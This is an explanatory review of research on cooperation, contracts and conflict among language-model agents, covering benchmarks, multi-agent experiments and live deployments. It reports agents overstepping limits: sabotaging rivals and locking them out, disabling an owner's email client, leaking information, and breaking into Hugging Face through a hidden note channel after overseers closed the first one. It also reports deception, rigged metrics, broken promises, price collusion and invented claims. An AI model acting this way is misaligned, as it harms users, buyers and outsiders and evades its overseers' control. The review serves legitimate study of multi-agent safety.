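The agents were less reliable at dividing the gain. Under one contract, an agent called Gizmo would earn 48 emeralds from iron and its partner, Glitch, would earn 30 from diamonds. Glitch asked Gizmo to transfer 14 emeralds and wrongly said this would leave them equal. It would have left Gizmo with 34 and Glitch with 44. Gizmo countered with 9, which would have given each 39. They settled on 11 after Glitch argued that diamonds take more effort to mine. The arithmetic error affected only the split, because any transfer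 leaves the total at 78.

The agents also played a version of Cleanup in which giant mushrooms grow back only while the river has little slime. They did better under a contract that gave each agent one permanent job than under one that had them swap jobs regularly, and they did worst with no contract. These experiments, which Yocum and colleagues call preliminary, show that language models can negotiate a useful contract, but they don't show how often the models will do so.

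### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues made the first side-by-side comparison of mechanisms. Their benchmark, CoopEval, covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. The team instructed each model to maximise its own points. The prompts left out the games' names and used neutral labels for the actions, so that a model could not simply repeat text about a famous game from its training data.

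One of the four games is the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example. Another is a public goods game in which three players can each put 1 into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.

In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing.

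In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, they earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead. Undercutting is also profitable at 4 and at 3, which leads both sellers to name 2 and earn 2 each.

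Every possible combination of models played each game under each mechanism three times, except under reputation, where partners changed every round. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
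|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, higher-order records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, first-order records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and it contributed to the public good in only about a fifth of cases. By contrast, Li and Shirado found that several models without reasoning cooperated in almost every trial. Tewolde and colleagues suspect the results differ because developers now train all their models on written-out reasoning, including models that answer directly. The instruction to maximise points may also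 explain part of the difference.

### How the models wrote their own rules

In CoopEval, each player proposes a mediator or a contract, and the players then vote on the proposals. A mediator proposal specifies what the mediator will do for one client, for two clients and so on. A contract proposal gives a whole number for each action. If the number is positive, a player that takes the action collects that many points from the others, and if it is negative, the player gives points to them. Each player can approve any number of proposals, and the one with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Players then decide whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.

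In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract makes cooperation the dominant strategy if its payments favour cooperating over defecting by more than 1, as the fine of 1.5 does in the earlier example.

The models proposed contracts that made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the failures in the prisoner's dilemma came from Qwen, whose contracts made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but did not make cooperation dominant. In this game, that means they shifted payments by exactly 1, which removes the gain from defecting but gives an agent no reason to prefer cooperating.

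The trust game was harder. The second player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so a contract has to shift payments by at least 10 to prevent this. Claude did so in 83% of its proposals and the other models in 50–67%.

Mediators had a similar success rate in the two easier games, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, where delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of proposals. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. A typical mistake is to have the mediator cooperate even when only one player delegates, because the other player can then defect and get 3 instead of 2.

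Voting made up for many of the bad proposals, because the group needs only one good proposal. If two agents each propose a working contract 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one proposal works 96% of the time. In most games, at least one proposal won everybody's approval in 70–90% of cases. Players signed the winning contract even more often.

### Why equally powerful mechanisms gave unequal results

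In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in all four games, so Tewolde and colleagues did not expect such large differences. One likely reason is that the mechanisms differ in how much an agent has to guess about others.

A good contract requires no trust in the other players, and a good mediator requires very little. Repeated play works only if an agent expects its partner to reciprocate. With reputation, the agent must expect reciprocation from players it has not yet met and trust them to interpret its record correctly. On average, contracts produced the best results, followed by mediators, repeated play and reputation.

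The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the reasons that models gave for their moves. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. The models often considered trust and how to influence others' later moves in repeated play and under reputation, but rarely did so with mediators and contracts.

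Repeated play scored 0.77 in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 0.33 in the three-player public goods game, where an agent that retaliates against one free rider also hurts the third player. Contracts did slightly better with three players than with two, because a fine affects only the player whose action triggered it.

Under reputation, the models also failed to reciprocate. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, and they defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. An agent therefore gained little from a good record but was harmed by a bad one, even if it got the bad record by punishing a defector.

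The models did better with first-order records than with higher-order ones, although only higher-order records show whether a defection was a justified punishment. This may be partly because CoopEval showed only the last three rounds, too few to apply the standing norm in full. The nested histories are also long and hard to follow.

With first-order records in the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% and 90%. This is puzzling, because a selfish agent has more reason to protect its reputation when the game is likely to continue. Each average comes from only three runs, but the results suggest that the models did not weigh future rounds as the theory assumes.

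Other mechanisms did better than contracts in some games. Repeated play did better in the trust game, where good contracts were harder to write. In a Stag Hunt run by Tewolde and colleagues, reputation raised the average payoff from 3.67 to at least 4.89 out of 5, while contracts raised it only to 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen did especially badly under contracts. Proposing, voting and signing give a weak model more chances to make a mistake, and contracts had less room to help in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium.

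The average payoff can also be high when the division is unequal. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, because it collected payments from others. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, averaged 0.56. It did worst in the public goods game, where it earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed. That figure has a margin of error of 0.62, so a few extreme contracts may be responsible.

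### When better-earning models spread

Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to models that earn more, using replicator dynamics, a standard method from evolutionary game theory. The six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average gain share and the others lose it.

Without a mechanism, this pressure drives out the few cooperators, and the average payoff falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With a mechanism, selection instead raises the average to 0.99 under repeated play and to almost exactly 1 with mediators and contracts. Once defecting no longer yields a higher payoff than cooperating, the models that defect or fail to use the mechanism properly lose share.

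In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started as the second-best earner and ended as the second-worst. Its early success had depended on the mix of models around it. GPT-4o also lost share in most cases. It sometimes concluded that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts outperformed mediators at first, but the two performed about equally well after selection. The initial gap came largely from GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to a good mediator. An operator that admits any model may therefore gain more from contracts than an operator whose users all choose capable models.

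The simulation only changes how common each model is. The models do not learn, and nobody designs a new agent to exploit the mechanism. Piche and colleagues found that a small model could learn to exploit a larger one by practising against it, so a test of contracts that allowed this kind of learning would be harder to pass. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply the simulation to the reputation games, because those games do not give a separate payoff for each pairing of models.

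### Agents that read each other's programs

CoopEval leaves out readable programs, which other researchers have tested separately. An agent first has to understand the program it reads. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

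To check that the models were following the logic, the researchers removed comments and replaced informative names, since a name like "TitForTat" reveals a program's strategy. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden and 84% when every name in the code was a meaningless string. In the earlier example, 75% accuracy is enough to support cooperation. But the programs' writers were not trying to mislead a reader, and the models made more mistakes with programs that choose at random.

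Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents, all based on Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. After every ten-round game, each agent saw its opponent's code and could rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents wrote programs with misleading features but did not earn much more than their opponents. The honest agents lost a modest amount of reward to the other two types. They often added defences against weaknesses that an opponent might exploit.

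The programs soon stopped reading each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. The agents still studied their opponents' code between games, and only about 10% of their later programs showed no response to it. Because the agents met the same opponent repeatedly, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of their cooperation, so the experiment is a weak test of whether readable code can support cooperation in a single encounter.

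In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable under selection, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coins game, purely selfish agents took over from any starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that honest agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easier to code than a reciprocal strategy for a game with movement.

### Strategies in plain language

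Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 equally or keeps all of it, and the other player has no say. Each player's document describes how that player will act as dictator, which can depend on the contents of the other player's document. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

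Nine strategies played a tournament in which each took both roles against every strategy, including itself. Mirror, which shares with a player only if that player would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes scored 40.4.

Mirror has the same circularity problem as programs that simulate each other. When it meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. This result came from the judge's own tendency, whereas proof-based programs need a theorem to reach it. Two other judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with at least 96% of Claude Opus 4.6's 81 decisions, so the outcome did not depend on one model.

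The strategies that came second and third treat unconditional givers differently. One punishes players that share with defectors, because sharing helps defectors survive. The other punishes any player that would take from an unconditional giver. When Glass simulated strong selection, unconditional givers died out in about 80% of starting mixes. In the other 20%, they were protected and survived. Agents cooperated fully in both cases, so the starting mix determined only which norm prevailed.

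Cooperation requires a smaller sacrifice in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma, relative to what the other player gains. Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43, so the gain is about five times the loss. In the running example, the gain is twice the loss. The judge also carries out every strategy exactly as the judge understands it, so no player can publish a generous document and then act selfishly. A real agent could do that unless something else, such as a mediator, controlled its moves.

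### Contracts in code and in words

Contracts in CoopEval consist of a few numbers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* studies richer agreements in a two-player board game called CT-Bench. The players cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

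Players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can break those promises. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can reach the goal without help. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only one player needs help. Each of six models played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish and cooperate only if it would benefit.

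Before moving, the players had eight turns to negotiate a contract. The researchers tested three kinds:

- In a code contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. Another model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and the game makes the payments automatically.
- In a natural-language contract, they negotiate over the same thing, but the conversation itself is the contract. At each move, a judge model reads it and decides whether the move is covered.
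- In a points contract, each player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal.

On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and only 46% with a natural-language contract.

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so most still had to arrange more help during the game. Players with code contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while players with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When players with natural-language contracts declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code contracts. The paper concludes that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement and overlooked what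 it left out.

Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers checked 1,155 moves that the judge approved and found three mistakes. This check would not reveal moves that the judge wrongly refused. But frequent refusals would have reduced the number of covered squares, and that number was similar for both kinds of contract.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of code. Players with a code contract also received a list of the covered squares and had to confirm it, while the others had only a long conversation to refer to. A short summary in plain English might have worked just as well. Testing such a summary would show whether operators need contracts that a program can execute or only contracts that are easy to check.

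The benefit also varied widely between models. The next table gives the percentage of games in which both players reached the goal, across all 80 boards.

| Model | No contract | Code | Natural language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 95 | 94 | 62 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 86 | 65 | 80 |
| Llama Scout | 71 | 69 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44 | 80 | 65 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 76 | 55 | 46 |
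| Qwen-3-30B | 26 | 68 | 29 | 28 |

Code contracts helped the three models that did worst without one and made little difference to the others. Natural-language contracts did the most harm to Llama Maverick, which had hardly needed a contract, but they helped GPT-4.1 and the larger Qwen model.

Most models played each board only once with each kind of contract. GPT-4.1 played five times, and the extra games changed its completion rate with natural-language contracts by 10 percentage points. The 33-point gap between code contracts and natural-language contracts is much larger than that, but the 15-point gap between natural-language contracts and no contract is less certain.

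Contracts matter less when neither side has to wait for the other to keep a promise. In another version of the game, players swapped chips immediately. On the boards where each needed the other, they earned 93% of the maximum joint reward without a contract. Natural-language contracts still lowered that figure to 64%.

### Who gained on unequal boards

On the boards where only one player needed help, that player earned 68% more with a code contract than without one. The player that could finish alone had no significant gain. This is the opposite of the result in the theory of formal contracts, where the proposer takes the whole gain. The stronger player opened the negotiation and could have refused a deal, yet in 49% of cases the contract had each side pay for the same number of squares.

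The models may have fallen back on an equal split because a better deal was hard to find. To profit from a code contract, the stronger player must work out a new route and negotiate for the squares along it at the same time. Bargaining over points is simpler, and the stronger player did much better at it. In 39% of points contracts on these boards, only one player was promised anything by the other, and for the two Qwen models the share was 74%.

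Such a contract can still benefit both sides. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, with nothing owed in return. The weaker player needed a single red chip. The stronger player would lose 5 points by giving it up, for a net gain of 13. The weaker player could expect to finish with more than 50 points after handing over the 18, instead of none.

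In practice, points contracts left both players better off than they could have been alone on only 10% of the unequal boards. A points contract rewards a player when its partner finishes, but it does not oblige the player to hand over any chips. The players still had to arrange the help and carry it out, and they often failed to.

Bargaining power also depended on what each player knew about the other. When the researchers hid each player's position and chips from the other, GPT-4.1's advantage as the stronger player fell from 12.9 points to 5.1. An agent that reveals how badly its principal needs a deal can expect worse terms.

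Pairing different models showed how contracts protect against exploitation. On boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B moved first and kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 34 of 43. Without a contract, Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a code contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. Since Qwen also earned more under the contract, a selfish principal would have had reason to sign.

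### Contracts that agents can break

In CoopEval and CT-Bench, the software carries out the contract, so a player cannot sign and then refuse to pay. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examines agents that must carry out their contracts themselves over time. The agents broke these contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade.

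The agents were also poor negotiators. Their contracts were worth less than those negotiated by a simple program that concedes by a fixed rule. The agents left out terms for what should happen if circumstances changed, although the ability to write such terms is a main advantage of natural language.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models hired other models and chose how to pay them. The hiring models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and their behaviour moved closer to the game's equilibrium when they deliberated for longer.

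These results come from small games, and developers have since replaced many of the models with much stronger ones. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to study the hold-up problem, in which one party invests in a deal first and the other can then press the investor to accept worse terms. It covers 96 business scenarios and includes a version without the instruction to maximise. That version can help separate a model's own inclinations from its obedience to a selfish prompt, which CoopEval and CT-Bench cannot do.

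A principal can also use the prompt to discourage an agent from breaking contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents broke fewer contracts when the prompt forbade it or gave them reason to expect future dealings. But these prompts often reduced the agents' gains substantially, so a principal that cares only about profit might leave them out. The paper therefore argues that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives.

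## What agents do when they share real or realistic systems

In the experiments with contracts and mediators, researchers told the models which moves they could make and how the rules worked. Agents in a shared codebase or an online market often aren't told these things. They may have to discover that other agents are present, work out what those agents want, and decide whether to fight, give way or make a deal.

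### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model received incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language, but the target language was different for each copy. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested. It got the idea from behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

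Agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They cut off their rivals' access, shut down their programs and disguised their own code as another agent's. Each agent does best if the others give way, as in the game of Chicken, but if none of them does, no user gets a working backend.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict was unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or went unresolved.

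In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted and that nobody was being hostile. They apologised to each other in notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. But the 98% figure measures only how the episodes ended. In some runs, agents based on the Mythos models locked their rivals out first and restored access later. A more capable model can take forceful action faster, so a bystander could suffer harm before the truce.

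Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do. The models differ in many other ways, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation. It does show that copies of the same model do not always cooperate, at least when they start out unaware of each other.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner keep the backend. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two accepted the result.

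Nobody had told the agents to make this agreement, and nothing enforced it. A selfish agent might agree to such a contest, because a chance of winning is better than endless conflict, but it would have no reason to honour the result if it lost. By honouring it, the losers cooperated more than the theory of selfish agents predicts. This harmed their users, because the losers abandoned their instructions and got nothing in return. A loyal agent would at least have asked its user first, and under a formal contract, a party that expected to lose could have demanded compensation before signing.

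### Scarce capacity and shared work

Anthropic also observed a social dilemma that resembles overfishing. It had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. An agent could get its own jobs through by asking more often, but the system slowed down for everyone if they all did. Without another way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with automated requests 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

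One reason for such failures is that agents based on the same model tend to make the same choice. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their first code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once. Similarity can therefore lead agents to defect together as easily as to cooperate. Agents with different histories, or from different developers, would probably vary more.

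Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules for a shared resource, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' prompts and model. Its tests of forums used agents that shared a goal and so had no reason to defect. In one test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They could divide the work as they liked and review each other's findings. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

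With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), or about 10 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the group's findings came from outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Without those, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore have come from the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so using both would find more than either alone.

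Coordination was harder when agents depended on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. In the largest groups, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few made it into the shared version, often because they conflicted. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

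The researchers also varied how the groups were organised. Some prompts told the agents to form teams, some prescribed the teams, and some made one agent chief executive. These changes made little difference, whereas the choice of model made a large one. That favours training over rules, but only over weak rules, because the prompts changed the agents' instructions but not their incentives.

Even agents with a common goal may fail to share what they know. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favored the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time. Groups based on Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups based on the other models in 17–36%. Giving agents a cooperative goal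 would not fix this, since these agents already had one.

### Dealing with other people's agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents represent people with different interests. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on their own. In the market whose deals were real, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

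Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of the four runs, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. However, Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform.

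The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Contract theory assumes that a party refuses a deal that leaves it worse off. In practice, an agent decides for the party, who may be unable to tell whether another agent would have got more.

Project Deal shows that agents can find trades that suit both their principals without a fixed protocol. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because the agents had been told to trade, were all Claude models, and represented colleagues who had volunteered. One employee asked for an agent that would come across as nice. The agents also could not break a deal, because people handed over the goods.

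A larger trial involved residents of a temporary community in California. The Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 personal agents took part for four weeks and helped to allocate a shared treasury. Agents compared their principals' needs and suggested meetings when both sides seemed likely to benefit. According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, they suggested 572 meetings, and both people accepted 147 of them. An introduction takes little effort and either person could decline, so this was more a problem of finding partners than a social dilemma. The agents also drafted a constitution for themselves without being asked. This is evidence that they can write rules, but not that they will follow them.

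An agent can also help people it should refuse. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe six agents that ran in a live laboratory environment in February 2026, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher had twice approved a more drastic step, the agent disabled its own email client, so its owner could no longer use the account. In other cases, agents gave outsiders sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to each other. Unconditional cooperators have a similar weakness, but these agents had no explicit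 goal of helping everyone and instead failed to distinguish their owners from other people who made requests.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often they do. They also removed restrictions and ignored the software maker's advice against letting untrusted people talk to the agents. People prompted most of what the agents did. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions, so the study provides little evidence of whether they would seek agreements on their own.

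How an agent treats copies of the same model may poorly predict how it treats other agents. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company Emergence AI put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days. The agents had to earn credits to survive, could steal from or attack each other, and could vote for laws that nothing enforced. In a town of Claude agents, nobody committed a crime and all ten survived. In a town that mixed models from four developers, there were 352 crimes and only three agents survived, and the Claude agents began to steal and intimidate. A town of GPT agents had only two minor crimes, but all ten agents ran out of credits within a week while they discussed how to cooperate.

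There was only one town of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Agents may also act differently when they recognise a test. Huxiu cites a review of 576 social simulations in which 65.2% of the models could guess the purpose of the study. Some of the group behaviour disappeared or reversed when the simulations were rerun.

### Promises that nothing enforces

The longest record of agents operating together comes from the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they all share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals, including raising money for charity and selling merchandise. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents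 working eight hours a day.

Tekofsky warns against treating the Village as a controlled experiment. There is only one copy of each model, so an odd habit could come from the model itself or from that copy's memory. The operators also removed o3 after it repeatedly misled the others. According to the AI Village blog, most of the goals are collaborative, so peaceful behaviour there does not show how the same agents would act as rivals.

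The agents did help each other in at least one contest, where the goal was to complete the most video games in a week. Some announced in a shared chat which games they were beating, and others copied their choices and scored higher than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the contest without the chat, agents stuck with whatever game they had tried first. The announcements may have come from a habit of reporting progress rather than from generosity towards competitors.

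A loan in August 2026 tested whether an agent would keep a promise at its own expense. Claude Opus 4.6 had the goal of making as much play money as possible on Manifold, a prediction market. It started with 500 units and borrowed 5,000 from a stranger. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary page written by another Claude model, quotes the agent's later account. According to that account, the agent said on 5 August that it fully intended to repay. Two days later it refused because repayment contradicted its goal, and it bet against its own repayment for profit.

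In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer called floomf2653 reconstructed the episode from time-stamped recordings. On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 was still considering selling its holdings at a loss to repay the loan by the deadline. Then somebody broke into its account and took most of its money, which was later returned. GLM-5.2, an agent whose job was to look after the other agents' well-being, began describing requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. Within the hour, Opus 4.6 changed a note in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan. The next day it said it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

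The recordings show this order of events, but the viewer only inferred that GLM-5.2's messages caused the refusal. A simpler explanation is that an agent told to maximise its money had no reason to repay an unsecured loan once the deadline arrived. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the agent broke its promise, much as agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* broke contracts when it was convenient. The losers of the Mythos 5 contests kept their word though they were similarly free to break it, so neither case supports a general rule about whether agents keep agreements.

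Reputation and contracts both depend on a record of who did what, but the Village shows that a record alone is not enough. Kozobarich describes a week in which the agents built a game together while a daily dice roll secretly made some of them saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said it. Another agent produced the time-stamped log, but the group still doubted the log because the denial was so confident.

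The group also punished innocent agents. One agent claimed to see a hidden message in GPT-5's badly indented code, and the others voted GPT-5 out. They voted out another agent after a technical fault, and let the vote stand even after a human administrator explained the fault. One of them noted in its memory that the agent had falsely blamed the platform. An agent built to cooperate only with cooperators would have kept punishing the excluded agent. An enforced contract would have the same problem if the agents decided who had broken it.

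### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Agents sometimes cooperate readily at someone else's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price as sellers with the same wholesale costs, and told each to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a market normally undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

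Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence than the explicit agreement, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price. A better measure of collusion would be how far the price stayed above cost.

These agents had no built-in concern for each other and no contract, yet they escaped their social dilemma by colluding at the buyers' expense. Adding either one would make such collusion more stable. A seller with a habit of reciprocity would hold its price for as long as the others did, and a contract could fine any seller that undercut the rest. Someone outside the agreement, such as a competition authority, has to protect the buyers.

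The same tendency appeared in a business simulation by the company Andon Labs. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded on prices but also deceived its competitors, exploited one that was desperate and lied to customers about refunds. An agent that fixes prices with rivals may do so only because it is profitable, and may cheat them when that is more profitable.

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports a more serious case, outside a test market, in which agents at OpenAI left messages for each other while pursuing a task. In early July the company took away their ability to post messages, but as in the price experiment, closing one channel did not end the coordination. The agents found another way to leave messages, and on 9 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The messages and the break-in are on record, but it is Fortune's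 interpretation that the agents decided by themselves to collaborate because it would be faster.

Agents can also harm outsiders without planning to, by reinforcing each other's mistakes. In 2025, Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects. Most of the emails contained invented claims about charity partnerships or users, though only dozens reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, politely turned down the agents' tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Kozobarich recounts that the agents recorded the reply as a sign of interest, repeated that claim to each other and eventually told people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

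It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate. Tekofsky and her colleagues reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did. Most of the false claims came with no such statement, so a monitor that looks only for stated intentions would miss many of the harmful claims.

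## Who writes, interprets and enforces the contract

In the simulations, a program subtracted each fine directly from an agent's reward, and the designers knew every state the game could reach. Companies whose agents make deals with each other have neither advantage. Someone will have to supply the terms their contracts leave out and make the losing side pay.

### The vase in the way

A complete contingent contract specifies the reward for every action in every state of the world. The formal contracting theorem relies on contracts close to this ideal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write complete contracts. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys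 the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. In one example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that a court might make her pay for the damage, her employer might fire her and other people would think badly of her. Lawyers call these unwritten duties implied terms.

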